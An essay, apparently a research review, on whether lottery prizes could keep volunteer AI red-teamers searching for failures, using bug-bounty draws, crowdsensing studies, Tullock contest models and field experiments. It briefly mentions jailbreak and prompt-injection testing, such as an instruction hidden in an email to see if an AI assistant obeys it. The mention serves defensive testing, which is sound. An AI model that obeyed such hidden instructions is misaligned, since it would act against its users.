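# Paying volunteer AI red-teamers by lottery: would random prizes keep people searching for failures?

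## What is being proposed, and what it would replace

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail, so that the people responsible for it can record and repair the failures. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, or hide an instruction in an email to see whether an AI assistant that reads the email obeys it. Companies have staff for this work but also turn to outside security and AI researchers for help with elusive problems, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which runs such programmes for clients. The proposal is to pool the money that would otherwise pay these outsiders small fees and award it by lottery.

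The proposal responds to a practical problem: searching for failures takes hours and usually finds nothing. When Anthropic invited outsiders to break through the safeguards on a demonstration version of its Claude model, HackerOne counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, or nearly 900 per person. Four teams earned a reward. Finding one bad answer may not be enough. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant in the 2024 exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON explains that the organisers wanted flaws missing from the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model should and should not do. OpenAI (2026) accepts certain attacks on AI agents in its public safety bounty only if they work at least half the time, so a tester who succeeds once has to repeat the attack.

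A small fee can look hardly worth those hours. Wordfence (2024), a security company for websites built on WordPress, advertised a minimum of $5 for a flaw in some plugins. If the search and the write-up take two hours, that is $2.50 an hour. Few people would do the paperwork to claim a payment as small as 25 cents. Patchstack, which also collects reports on WordPress software, required researchers under its 2025 rules to send an invoice with their full name and address, and paid 30 days after announcing the final results.

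Both companies run bug bounties, an older practice in computer security that AI programmes copy. A company lists the systems that outsiders may attack. A tester who finds a flaw reports it with the steps to reproduce it, and the company pays once it has confirmed the flaw. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, described how the same arrangement could cover the behaviour of an AI model, and noted that participants earn rewards for the issues they spot but no base salary. Payment therefore depends on a valid report, which is a submission that the organiser has checked and accepted as a real, in-scope failure not already known. eWEEK's *Vendors Finding Value in Bug Bounty Programs* gives an old count from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, in which 7,958 of 37,227 submissions over 30 months, about one in five, contained valid vulnerabilities.

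The precedent for a lottery comes from crowdsensing, in which volunteers' phones collect data such as noise levels, traffic speeds or photographs. A few of these projects have paid volunteers by lottery. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing*, Restuccia, Das and Payton (2015) write that such projects depend completely on people being willing to send accurate and current data, which is why researchers have put so much work into rewards. They also warn that most reward schemes encourage abuse because they pay whatever the quality of the data.

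Red-teamers resemble these crowdsensing volunteers in some ways, but working for a lottery prize is a bigger gamble for them. A phone can take a noise reading in seconds, sometimes without its owner's help, and the reading nearly always counts, so the volunteer's only gamble is the draw. A red-teamer also risks searching all evening and finding nothing to submit.

An organiser would also like the same testers to come back for months. Developers retrain and replace their models, so testers who search in spring learn little about the system on offer in autumn, and fixing one failure can cause another. Testers who have spent forty evenings on a company's models should also, presumably, have learned where they tend to break. This second reason rests more on common sense than on measurement, but companies act on it. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, pays milestone bonuses for the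 number and quality of a researcher's reports over time, and invites the best contributors into a private programme with higher rewards.

### Four ways to pay

A fixed payment is a set sum for each accepted piece of work, called a micro-payment when the sum is small. An organiser might pay 25 cents for each properly logged attempt to break the model, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Testers know beforehand what their work will earn, but the organiser pays for many attempts that find no failures.

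A bounty is paid only for a valid report, and is usually larger for more serious failures. It moves the risk of finding nothing from the organiser to the tester.

Contests, which give prizes to the best-ranked participants, are common in AI red-teaming. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) promised money only to the top four teams. In CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a game in which players manipulate AI agents, the top scorer in each of three acts wins that act's entire prize. Judges, rather than a scoreboard, can decide the ranking. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest Rules* (2022), judges weighed how far an entry helped the company understand realistic harms, how novel it was, and whether it suggested new ways to gather feedback. Rethink Priorities reports that this contest had 1,500 entries and 20 prizes.

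A lottery picks winners at random. Participants earn tickets, each worth one entry in the draw, by meeting a stated condition such as filing a valid report. More work may improve their odds but never guarantees a prize, so a weak tester with one ticket can win when a strong tester with thirty does not.

People usually compare a lottery with a sure payment by expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. A 1-in-100 chance of $25 has an expected value of $25 × 1/100, or 25 cents, so over many draws it costs the organiser the same on average as a sure payment of 25 cents.

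A fixed payment of $0.25 per accepted report and a 1% chance of $25 have the same average value, but they feel different to testers. After 100 accepted reports, every tester on the fixed payment has $25. Testers in the lottery also have $25 on average, but about 37% of them have won nothing (0.99¹⁰⁰), another 37% have won once, and 26% have won at least twice. The proposal relies on people working harder for the chance of $25 than for a certain $0.25, perhaps because of probability weighting, the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are. The lottery would also reduce administration, because the organiser would process, on average, one payment of $25 instead of a hundred payments of $0.25.

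The example assumes that every ticket has the same odds, however many people enter. An organiser who promises fixed odds cannot know in advance how much they will pay out. Most real draws have a fixed prize, so the value of a ticket depends on how many tickets are in the draw. If the prize is V, a tester holds t tickets and all testers together hold T, the tester's expected value is V × t/T. With a $25 prize, each ticket is worth 25 cents if there are 100 tickets in the draw and about 6 cents if there are 400. A fixed-prize lottery therefore pays less for each piece of work as it attracts more work.

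The calculation should also include the evenings when a tester finds nothing. If a tester files a valid report on one evening in five, and each report has a 1-in-100 chance in the draw, the tester will win on average one evening in 500. A 25-cent bounty for each valid report has the same expected value, 5 cents per evening, but pays out a hundred times as often.

### What earns a ticket

Organisers can hand out tickets in at least three ways: one to each person who qualifies, one for each valid report, or more tickets for more severe failures.

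Bug-bounty companies already have points scales that would work for the severity-weighted version. HackenProof's *Christmas Gifts Hunt* awarded 100 points for a critical vulnerability, 50 for a high one and 30 for a medium one, and ranked participants by their totals. Giving participants one ticket per point would turn this into a lottery. The table below does this for three hypothetical testers competing for a single prize, and shows each tester's chance of winning under the three rules.

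| Tester | Valid reports | One ticket per person | One ticket per valid report | Tickets weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 critical | 33% | 14% | 36% |
| B | 5 medium | 33% | 71% | 54% |
| C | 1 medium | 33% | 14% | 11% |

With one ticket per person, B's last four reports add nothing to B's chance of winning. The rule helps beginners, but it gives nobody a reason to file a second report. Anyone who can pass for several people also gets extra tickets, so the organiser has to check identities. Under Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* rules for an AI red-teaming competition, each person may have only one account, and duplicates risk disqualification.

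Giving a ticket for every valid report rewards persistence, and B gains most. But it also gives five small findings five times as many tickets as one serious finding, and it tempts testers to split a single flaw into several reports. Bounty programmes face the same problem. *Patchstack Bug Bounty Guidelines & Rules (2026 edition)* (Sveikauskas, 2022, since updated by the company) requires researchers to combine findings of the same type into one report.

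Weighting by severity makes A competitive again, but someone has to grade every report, and the points for each grade are a matter of choice. HackenProof counts a critical flaw as two high ones. Snyk's *The Big Fix Raffle Official Rules*, which concern flaws that participants repair, award four points for a critical flaw and three for a high-level one. Switching from one scale to the other would change the odds substantially even if no tester did anything differently.

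### Joining, working and staying

People who say that a reward "works" may mean that more people join, that participants do more, or that they stay longer. The last of these is retention, the share of participants still contributing after a given time. The total number of reports is roughly the number of people, times the reports each files in a month, times the months each stays. A hundred testers who file two reports a month for three months produce 600 reports, and so do 600 people who file one report each and never return. The total does not distinguish these groups, but an organiser who needs experienced testers next year would much rather have the first.

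Companies sometimes offer separate bonuses for joining and for coming back. In *Kicking off Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, the software-hosting company GitHub offered new researchers a 20% bonus on their most severe valid report and returning researchers 10%.

The lottery's effect also depends on how testers earn tickets. One ticket per person mostly rewards joining, while one ticket per report rewards output. Either does little to retain testers unless the draws recur and each entry requires a new report.

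### Draws that have already taken place

Bug-bounty companies have drawn winners at random, and at least one did so for reports of flaws in real products. From October to December 2016, Bugcrowd ran a draw for reports on "thick client" software, meaning programs such as antivirus software that run on the user's own computer. Every valid report that did not duplicate an earlier one counted as an entry. Bugcrowd drew one $500 winner for each month and a fourth from all the reports that had not yet won.

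It then repeated the promotion for the first three months of 2017 with a larger pool of $2,500, as Bugcrowd's *Thick Client Promotion Final Winners, Program Extension* (2017) announced. Losing entries from earlier draws stayed in the final draw, so a researcher who filed in January and then left could still win at the end of March.

Bugcrowd (2017) reported that valid submissions rose 200% in February, and at the end of the promotion it reported a 100% increase, with more than 20 researchers filing successfully. These are the company's own figures, given without a starting count or a comparison group. Bugcrowd had also been launching more programmes with thick-client software in the months before the first draw, and it offered newcomers training materials. Either could have raised the number of reports without a lottery. The totals also don't show whether more researchers joined, whether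 each did more, or whether anyone stayed. Even without these problems, the results would not show what happens when a draw replaces the bounty, because the prize was a bonus on top of whatever the individual programmes offered.

Patchstack's draw was much smaller. Under the rules of May 2025, Patchstack guaranteed a monthly pool of $8,800, nearly all of it for the top 20 researchers, and gave $50, a little over half of one per cent of the pool, to one randomly selected person with at least one valid report. Patchstack's *Earn cash bounties by hunting for vulnerabilities in WordPress software*, an undated recruitment page, advertises two random $50 prizes, one reserved for people outside the top 20. But in the rules that took effect in June 2026, Sveikauskas listed monthly prizes for the top five only, and no random pick. The same rules impose a one-week ban for reports with incorrect AI-generated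 assumptions. A company trying to discourage careless reports may have little use for a prize that anyone can win with a single minor finding, though this is a guess about Patchstack's motives.

Intigriti's *How our community hacked our own XSS challenge* describes a third kind of draw, for a puzzle. In 2019 the company, another bug-bounty platform, planted a flaw in a web page and drew one winner from 114 valid solutions. It still uses a similar draw. For its March 2026 challenge, Intigriti (2026) promised €50 shop vouchers for three random correct submissions, as well as prizes for the first solver and the best write-ups. A draw suits a puzzle because everyone who solves it has found the same planted flaw. In a search for unknown failures, anyone who reports a failure that has already been reported would normally get no ticket, because the report is a duplicate.

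No AI red-teaming programme appears to have paid its testers by lottery, though some small giveaways may have gone unnoticed. The nearest case is a webinar exercise on a forum for software testers. PolinaKr (2026), in *Challenge*, invited members to play Gandalf, a practice game in which the player tries to trick an AI model, and to post a screenshot and one insight. A "lucky winner" would receive a gift box, which suggests a random draw but doesn't explicitly promise one. Players had 24 hours after the webinar to take part, which is far too short to show whether a random prize keeps people searching.

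## Theory and simulation: why a lottery might draw more effort than its cost

Nobody appears to have tried a lottery on AI testers, so the argument for one has to start from economic theory. The usual model is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Players put in effort to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. A draw with one ticket per valid report comes close to this if a tester who searches twice as long files twice as many valid reports.

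### The basic contest

Call the prize V dollars, and suppose an hour of a tester's time is worth c dollars. One tester works x hours, and all the testers together work X hours. The tester's expected gain is the prize times the chance of winning, minus the cost of the hours:

V × x/X − c × x

Each further hour adds to the chance of winning, but by less than the hour before. For a little extra work the chance rises at a rate of (X − x)/X² per hour, so a tester who cares only about the average outcome stops where V × (X − x)/X² = c. If there are n equally able testers and all of them reason this way, X equals n × x, and the condition gives

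x = (n − 1)V/(n²c)

Carpenter and Matthews (2015), in *Incentives and the Design of Charitable Fundraisers*, derive the same formula for charity raffles, with extra terms for the buyers' generosity. Each tester spends time worth (n − 1)V/n² on a chance at the prize that is worth V/n on average. The difference, V/n², is the tester's surplus, or what the tester gains on average by taking part. With a $1,000 prize and time worth $10 an hour, the formulas give these results:

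| Equal testers | Hours each | Hours in total | Chance of winning | Surplus each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% | $250 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10% | $10 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 97 | 3.3% | $1.11 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99 | 1% | $0.10 |

In the row for ten testers, each tester competes against nine others who work 81 hours in total. A ninth hour raises the tester's chance of winning from 8/89 to 9/90, which is worth $10.11. A tenth hour would add only $9.89, less than the hour costs, so the tester stops at nine.

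In this model a lottery never draws more effort than it costs. For a $1,000 prize, ten testers supply $900 worth of time and a hundred supply $990 worth, while an organiser who paid $10 an hour would get $1,000 worth. Raising the prize doesn't help, because the ratio of effort cost to prize in the classic Tullock contest is the same whatever the prize, as *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes. The lottery's one advantage is that the organiser needn't know what the testers' time is worth. If it is worth $5 an hour rather than $10, they work twice as many hours for the same prize, without anyone renegotiating a rate. But if a lottery is to beat a fixed payment by a wide margin, it must be because of how people think about chances.

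### What a growing crowd does to the surplus

The surplus is a tester's reason to come back for the next draw, and it shrinks quickly as more people take part. When the crowd grows from ten to a hundred, the organiser gains nine hours of work in total, while each tester's surplus falls from $10 to 10 cents. Keeping the surplus at $10 would take a prize of $100,000, which is a hundred times larger.

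Most of those hundred people would probably not join. Suppose that reading the rules and setting up an account takes an hour, worth $10. With ten testers, each one's surplus just covers that cost. With an eleventh, the surplus would fall to $8.26 each, and everyone would lose by taking part. If too many join by mistake, some should leave, which raises the surplus for the rest. This stabilises the number of testers, but in the model the experienced ones aren't necessarily those who stay.

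The organiser can reduce this effect but not remove it. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) proves that every Tullock contest becomes less rewarding for each contestant as more contestants join, including versions in which tickets rise more or less than proportionally with effort. Suppose tickets rise with the square root of effort, so that four times the work earns only twice the tickets. Equal testers then work half as long as they would if tickets were proportional to effort. With a hundred testers and a $1,000 prize, each works about half an hour and has a surplus of $5.05 instead of 10 cents, but the organiser gets 49.5 hours of work instead of 99.

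Carpenter and Matthews tested rules of this kind in charity raffles. Their assistants went door to door in Vermont selling tickets for a $500 restaurant voucher, and someone answered at 849 homes. The assistants had randomly assigned each home to one of four ticket rules, all giving five tickets for $5.

| Rule for extra tickets | Households giving | Average gift among givers | Average gift per household |
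|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the gift | 48% | $9.03 | $4.34 |
| More than proportional | 52% | $11.94 | $6.23 |
| Less than proportional | 46% | $7.80 | $3.59 |
| None: five tickets whatever the gift | 62% | $10.29 | $6.35 |

Giving all raffle buyers the same odds brought in the most people, and extra tickets for larger gifts raised the size of the gifts. The gentler flattening, which is closest to the square-root rule, did not raise participation. Carpenter and Matthews suspect that people found it hard to understand. Unlike testers, the raffle buyers were giving money to a poverty charity, and many gave more than the odds could justify. Still, the result is a reason to avoid a ticket formula that testers have to study before they see its point.

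### Dislike of risk

So far the testers have cared only about their average payoff. Most people also dislike risk, which should make them work less for a prize they will probably not win. *Risk-aversion and prudence in rent-seeking games* (Treich, 2010) derives this result for contests of any size, provided that players are also "prudent", which roughly means that an uncertain future makes them save more.

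Risk aversion can reduce effort substantially. Suppose testers would accept a sure $380 in place of a coin-flip for $1,000. If the same contest is solved with a standard utility function fitted to that preference (constant absolute risk aversion), ten such testers work 6.1 hours each instead of 9, and a hundred work 38 minutes each instead of an hour.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, works in the same direction. A tester who gives up an evening and wins nothing may count the evening as a loss. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox*, found that loss aversion significantly reduces the share of the prize's value that players spend on competing for it. Careful design may limit the reduction in effort. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) gives a formula for the most effort a designer can get from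 contestants whose effort is spent whether they win or lose. For ten contestants, that maximum is about 5% lower when the formula's loss-aversion parameter is 1 than when it is 0.

An organiser could also split the money. Ten prizes of $100 have the same expected value as one of $1,000 but leave fewer people with nothing, which should suit testers who dislike risk. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) describes earlier work in which risk-averse contestants put less effort into single-prize contests, in theory and in experiments.

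### Small chances that look bigger

The case for the lottery rests on probability weighting, which pulls the other way. In the theory of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who overrate small chances also underrate large ones. Zhao, Ma and Ji (2018), in *Generalized Lottery Trees*, use the standard formula for gains, in which a chance p receives the weight

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

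For a 1% chance, the numerator is 0.0603 and the denominator is 1.0903, so the weight is about 5.5%. A 5% chance gets a weight of about 13%, and a 10% chance about 19%. The weight equals the true chance at about 34% and is lower than the true chance above that point. For example, a 90% chance gets a weight of only 71%. In the same theory, a gain of x dollars has a subjective value of x^0.88, which grows a little more slowly than the money.

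Under these two formulas, a 1-in-100 chance of $25 is as attractive as 93 cents in cash. An organiser could then pay 25 cents on average and motivate people as much as a sure payment of 93 cents would.

The formulas shouldn't be trusted very far, though. A 1-in-10,000 chance of $2,500 also costs the organiser 25 cents on average, but under the formulas it is worth $4.19 in cash. Making the prize rarer and larger at the same average cost raises that figure without limit, whereas the value real people place on the prize must stop rising at some point. The formulas can also make a losing bet look attractive. In an example from *Optimal design of lottery with cumulative prospect theory* (2022), a player has a 90% chance of losing 0.1, a 9.5% chance of winning 0.1 and a 0.5% chance of winning 10. The player loses about 0.03 on average, yet someone who weights chances as the formulas assume can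 still want to play.

There is a further complication, because wanting a ticket is different from wanting more tickets. In the contest, a tester decides how long to work by asking what the next hour adds to the chance of winning. What counts is therefore how steeply the weight rises at that point, and the curve flattens quickly. With the weighted chance in place of the true one and money otherwise valued at face value, the $1,000 contest comes out like this:

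| Equal testers | Hours each, true chances | Hours each, weighted chances | Hours in total, weighted | Gain as the tester sees it | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 82 | $104 | $18 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 163 | $52 | −$21 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 308 | $24 | −$21 |

With ten testers, probability weighting makes the contest look much more attractive but slightly reduces the work. Each tester is already pleased with the 10% chance and sees little point in raising it to 11%. Weighting increases the hours worked only when there are more than about a dozen equal testers. With a hundred, the organiser gets 308 hours for $1,000, or about $3.25 an hour. The testers value that time at $10 an hour, so a lottery might draw effort worth more than it costs.

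The testers make up the difference. Each of the hundred enters the draw feeling $24 better off but loses time worth $21 on average. If the draw is monthly and the same hundred people enter with equal chances, 89% of them will have won nothing after a year. The central question for retention is whether they keep overrating their chances over those twelve months. The formula doesn't address this because it describes a single choice.

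A tester in an open contest also has to guess the odds, which depend on how hard other people are working. *Cognitive Ability and Tournament Entry* (2021) reports an experiment on three Korean populations, in which participants estimated their chances of winning a tournament. When the true odds fell tenfold, their estimates fell by a factor of only about 3.7. That fits the idea that people overestimate small chances of winning, at least before they have much experience of losing.

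People in laboratory contests try harder than the basic model predicts. Sheremeta's (2013) review, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that players in the median experiment spent 72% more than predicted. Four players who overspent by that much would together spend about 1.3 times the value of the prize. Distorted perceptions of the odds are only one of the explanations Sheremeta lists, along with mistakes and the pleasure of winning. In a three-player experiment in *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), a "joy of winning" worth about half the prize was enough to account for the extra spending.

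If people overspend because they enjoy winning, a contest with a visible champion might draw more effort than a lottery. Averages also hide the people who give up. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), an experiment with two rounds of bidding, participants bid nothing much more often than the theory predicted, while total bids exceeded the value of the prize about 10% of the time. Laboratory players also spend money in short sessions, which is easier to overdo than spending evenings searching. Sheremeta's review, *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018), found that despite the overspending, most of the theory's comparative predictions hold up, including those about how effort changes with the number of players. The prediction that each tester will do less as the crowd grows is therefore better supported than any particular number of hours.

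### Simple work and difficult work

Researchers in crowdsensing have mostly recommended lotteries for another reason, that weak players still have a chance to win. *Sustainable Incentives for Mobile Crowdsensing* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on ways to reward volunteers, compares lotteries with auctions. In the type of auction most like red-teaming, which AI companies would call a contest, everyone does the work and the best contribution wins the reward. Someone who can't be the best has no reason to enter. In a lottery "everyone has a chance to win", and Luo and colleagues expect people to stay longer because wins are spread more evenly. They argue this from how the two schemes work and don't measure it.

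A tester who could win may still find that entering isn't worth the effort. In *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) set out the known solution for Tullock contests between unequal players, in which anyone below a certain threshold makes no effort. Suppose an eleventh tester joins the ten in the $1,000 example but needs twice as long to find each failure. If the others work 90 hours in total, matching one hour of their work would add about $11 to the slower tester's expected winnings but cost $20, so the slower tester would not take part.

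Luo, Kanhere and others reached a more optimistic result in an earlier paper, *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests* (2015), where even the weakest player in the worked example contributes. But in that example, contribution grows with the square root of effort, so the first minutes of work are the most productive. In red-teaming, the first hours are probably the least productive, because people spend them reading the rules and trying attacks that the developer blocked long ago.

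A table in the 2017 tutorial gives reason to doubt that lotteries would suit AI testing. Luo and colleagues list lotteries as suitable for ordinary participants and for work that favours quantity over quality, such as small sensing tasks. They recommend auctions for strong participants and for work that takes effort and knowledge. They expect a lottery to attract many people who each contribute little, and an auction to attract few people who each contribute a lot. They find that neither generally produces a larger total contribution.

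Much of red-teaming falls on the unfavorable side of that table. Only four teams earned a reward in the Anthropic challenge, as one would expect if the work is difficult and takes skill. Duplicates don't count, so if a hundred people find the same easy failure, only one report counts. The basic contest makes this worse by spreading almost the same number of hours over more people. Suppose a tester needs five hours to learn how a system behaves and then finds one new failure every four hours. Ten testers working nine hours each would find ten failures, while a hundred testers working one hour each would find none because they would all still be learning the system.

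Some red-teaming resembles crowdsensing, in that the organiser needs many people to each do a little. For example, the organiser may want to know whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice in forty languages, or how often an attack that worked once will work again. A Tamil speaker with no background in security can be as useful here as an expert. A lottery fits this work reasonably well. For finding new and serious failures, Luo and colleagues' advice points towards contests or bounties, which both pay for results.

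### Better odds for people who keep losing

Luo and colleagues give more attention than most to people dropping out. They suggest, among other things, letting past losses improve a participant's future odds. They take the idea partly from an auction scheme by Lee and Hoh, in which volunteers name a price for their data and the organiser buys from the cheapest. The same people would otherwise lose every round, so the organiser gives losers a credit. If the credit is 50 cents per lost round, a volunteer who asks for $12 after four losses competes as if asking for $10, but still receives $12 if they win.

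A lottery might give each report one ticket, plus one more for every draw the tester has lost in a row. A tester with five losses and one report would hold six tickets. If the other 99 entrants were newcomers with one ticket each, that tester's chance of winning would be 5.7%, instead of 1% without the extra tickets.

In a large draw with the same entrants each time, credit for past losses barely improves a tester's chances, because nearly all of their rivals get it too. Suppose a hundred testers each file one report a month, with one winner a month. If five different people win the first five draws, the other 95 each hold six tickets in the sixth and have a 1.03% chance of winning, compared with 1% without the credit. The credit helps loyal testers much more when the crowd keeps changing, because it then takes chances away from newcomers. That might encourage people to stay, but it makes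 joining less attractive. The credit also gives testers a reason to file trivial reports just to build up losses.

Another suggestion is a prize that grows with the winner's contribution. In *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests*, Luo and co-authors calculated the best such prize for two players with different costs. It gave the organiser about 3.5 times as much profit as the best fixed prize, and the players did better too. It also stopped larger crowds from discouraging players, because each player's best effort no longer depended on the number of rivals. But this requires raising the prize as the crowd grows, to make up for the lower chance of winning, which an organiser with a fixed pool of money can't do. Such an organiser could still link the prize to quality, for example by paying the winner of the draw more if their report described a critical failure.

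### A simulated lottery for data quality

The most detailed case for lotteries in crowdsensing comes from a simulation by Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), *An Incentive Mechanism Based on Lottery for Data Quality in Mobile Crowdsensing*. They argue that volunteers who receive cash ask for too much, so a limited budget pays for too few people. In their scheme, the organiser keeps part of the budget as a prize pool and spends the rest on ordinary payments, so the lottery adds to a fee rather than replacing it.

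Each user chooses a quality score for their data, from 0 to 1, and names a price. Better data costs the user more. The organiser picks the users who offer the most value for their price, pays them, and gives each a lottery number with a 1-in-364 chance of winning. A winner receives the prize pool multiplied by their quality score, so a user with a score of 0.8 would get 80% of it. The lottery is meant to encourage users to lower their prices and improve their data.

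Hu and colleagues simulated 50 to 300 users with budgets of 500 to 1,000, and compared the lottery scheme with two earlier schemes that have no lottery. They report that the lottery improved participation by about 47–74% and the platform's profit by 14–66%. The participation range seems to be in percentage points. With 200 users, participation was 62.5% or 75.5% under the lottery, depending on how much of the budget went into the pool, compared with 20% and 17.5% under the other schemes. "Profit" here means the total value of the data, calculated by a formula, without subtracting payments. With 300 users and a budget of 800, it was 1,116 under the lottery, compared with 848 and 309 under the other schemes.

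Hu and colleagues report two different participant counts, 123 and 151, for the same simulation settings, with 200 users, a budget of 500 and 80% of it in the pool. The larger problem is that they programmed the simulated users with the weighting formula above, so that a 1-in-364 chance, or 0.27%, counts as 2.6%, nearly ten times as much.

The paper's formulas show how much depends on this. Suppose the budget is 500 and 70% of it, or 350, goes into the pool. A user in the middle of the range does best by providing a quality of 0.81, at a cost of 2.19. The lottery number is worth 0.78 on average but feels worth 3.79 to the user. The user would therefore do the work for almost no fee, so the organiser can afford to take on nearly everyone, which is also the result in the simulation.

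If users don't overweight their chance of winning, the scheme gives them no incentive to provide good data at a budget of 500. The paper's formula for the best quality then gives zero for every user, even the most able and least cautious, and even if the organiser puts the whole budget into the pool. Some other mixture of fee and prize might work on these users, but Hu and colleagues did not look for one.

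The simulation shows that an organiser can save money by offering small chances of a prize if people overrate those chances tenfold, but this follows almost directly from the assumption. It can't show whether real people overrate them that much, or for how long, and its simulated users never become discouraged and drop out.

Hu and colleagues require the expected number of winners per round to stay below one. In the setting where 198 of 200 users take part, nobody wins in about 58% of rounds, and the prize pool goes unpaid. An organiser using this scheme with real testers would have to tell them after most rounds that nobody had won.

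### Lotteries that reward recruiting

Zhao and colleagues treat this as a flaw. They require the whole announced budget to go to participants, because people will lose trust if they suspect that the organiser may keep the prize. They study the lottery tree, a draw in which participants improve their odds both by contributing and by recruiting others. The organiser records who recruited whom, and a recruiter gets some credit for the work of everyone further down that branch. The rules prevent anyone from gaining by posing as several people.

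The reward for recruiting can be too small to make up for the added competition. Under the simulation settings, a typical participant who does 10% of the work has a 9.2% chance of winning. If that participant had recruited another who also does 10%, the chance would be 9.6%. But if the second person had never joined, the first would have done a larger share of the work and had a 10.2% chance. Recruiting a new rival is therefore better than letting someone else recruit them, but a tester with a talented friend might still do best not to mention the lottery.

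Zhao and colleagues also compared a single large prize with splitting the same budget among everyone in proportion to their odds of winning. They recommend a single prize when the budget is small and the crowd is large, and splitting when the budget is large or the organiser needs only a few people. But under the standard formulas, anyone with less than about a 24% chance of winning should prefer the single prize at every budget, because a larger budget raises the appeal of both options by the same factor.

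Their trial contradicted the formulas on this point. It was a treasure-hunt game on a university campus in January 2018, with 82 registered users and twelve tasks over nine days. When up to 50 people could take part, the single prize attracted a larger share of active users than sharing did at a budget of 50 yuan, but a smaller share at 500 yuan. The number of active users fell over the nine days, and the single-prize task ran first at each budget. That order should have favored the single prize, so the result at 500 yuan is stronger evidence than the result at 50 yuan.

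## Experiments that paid crowds by lottery

Several research teams have compared paying people by lottery with paying them a fixed amount for the same small job, such as finding a booth at a conference, reporting graffiti, or thinking of odd uses for a brick. The theory has to assume that people will work harder for a small chance of a large prize than for a sure payment of the same average value, and these experiments can test that. Almost anyone could do these jobs, usually within minutes, so the experiments are a better test of who a lottery attracts than of how long it keeps people searching.

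### More people, less work from each

Rula, Navda and colleagues (2014), in *No “One-Size Fits All”*, ran a scavenger hunt at a Microsoft research conference in March 2013. Visitors could borrow a phone to play, and each player got ten easy clues. Each clue pointed to a demonstration booth, where the player scanned a barcode. On the first day, players earned a $5 coffee-chain gift card for every five clues they solved and another for keeping the phone for more than an hour. On the second day, they earned raffle tickets for the same things, and twenty players each won a $50 card at closing time.

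| | Micro-payments (day 1) | Lottery (day 2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who borrowed a phone | 39 | 57 |
| People who solved at least one clue | 23 | 39 |
| Clues solved | 99 | 120 |
| Median clues per active player | 4 | 2 |
| Total cost | $255 | $1,000 |
| Cost per solved clue | $2.58 | $8.33 |

The lottery produced 21% more solved clues and cost almost four times as much. But the two days also differed in ways besides the form of payment, some of which favoured the lottery and some of which counted against it.

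More people may have joined on the second day because the conference had more visitors that day (2,011, compared with 1,596 on the first). The share of visitors who joined rose only from 2.4% to 2.8%. If the two schemes were equally attractive, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

The cost comparison is unfair to the lottery. Rula and colleagues intended the two schemes to pay about the same on average, but twenty prizes turned out to be far too many for the number of players. With six prizes, the lottery would have cost $300, or $2.50 per solved clue, slightly less than the micro-payments. This estimate assumes the same people would have joined and done the same work for much worse odds, which nobody tested.

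The low output per person is harder to dismiss. Rula and colleagues estimate that a ticket was worth about $14 on average, so solving five clues earned a lottery player nearly three times what it had earned the day before. The estimate is a little high for anyone with several tickets, because nobody could win twice. Yet only 12 of the 57 players solved five clues, although the players couldn't know how good their odds were.

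Players also had little need to work for a ticket. Rula and colleagues suspect that the ticket for keeping the phone was enough for most of them. The odds they report imply 71 tickets in the draw. If every borrower kept the phone for an hour, 57 of those tickets required no clue-solving. An AI company that gave testers a ticket for signing up could similarly expect many new accounts and few reports.

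### The same price per submission

A trial in Spain ran its payment schemes at the same time, which avoided the problem of comparing different days. In *Do Monetary Incentives Influence Users’ Behavior in Participatory Sensing?*, Ngo, Casteleyn and colleagues (2018) recruited 230 people at a university, most of them students, to answer requests for data, called campaigns, through a phone app over 20 days. Seven campaigns each came in four versions that differed only in how they paid, and the app randomly gave each participant one version of each campaign.

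Four of the campaigns ran for the full 20 days. They covered graffiti, city incidents, citizen participation and WiFi signal strength. The table shows averages per campaign, with the cost calculated as if every submission were valid.

| Payment | Times opened | Submissions | Submissions per opening | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents for each valid submission | 171.25 | 133 | 78% | €0.25 |
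| Lottery with one €20 prize | 125.25 | 77.75 | 62% | €0.26 |
| €20 shared equally among submissions | 83.5 | 41 | 49% | €0.49 |
| Nothing | 39.75 | 19.25 | 48% | €0 |

The fixed payment brought in 71% more submissions than the lottery, but it also cost 66% more, at about €33 per campaign instead of €20. An organiser with only €20 could have paid for 80 submissions at 25 cents each, compared with the 78 that the lottery brought in for the same money.

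Some people would have taken part for nothing, so the cost of each extra submission is a fairer measure. Compared with the unpaid version, the lottery brought in 58.5 more submissions at 34 cents each, and the fixed payment brought in 113.75 more at 29 cents each. On this evidence, a lottery costs about as much as a fixed payment for simple work, although it should be much cheaper according to the theory of probability weighting. Under the standard weighting formula, a 1-in-78 chance of €20 should have appealed to participants as much as 87 cents in cash.

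The lottery did better against equal shares, bringing in nearly twice as many submissions for the same €20 per campaign. This comparison most closely matches the choice facing an organiser with a fixed pool of money, who can either draw a winner or divide the pool. Participants offered equal shares may have disliked not knowing how much they would get, or may have guessed correctly that it would be small.

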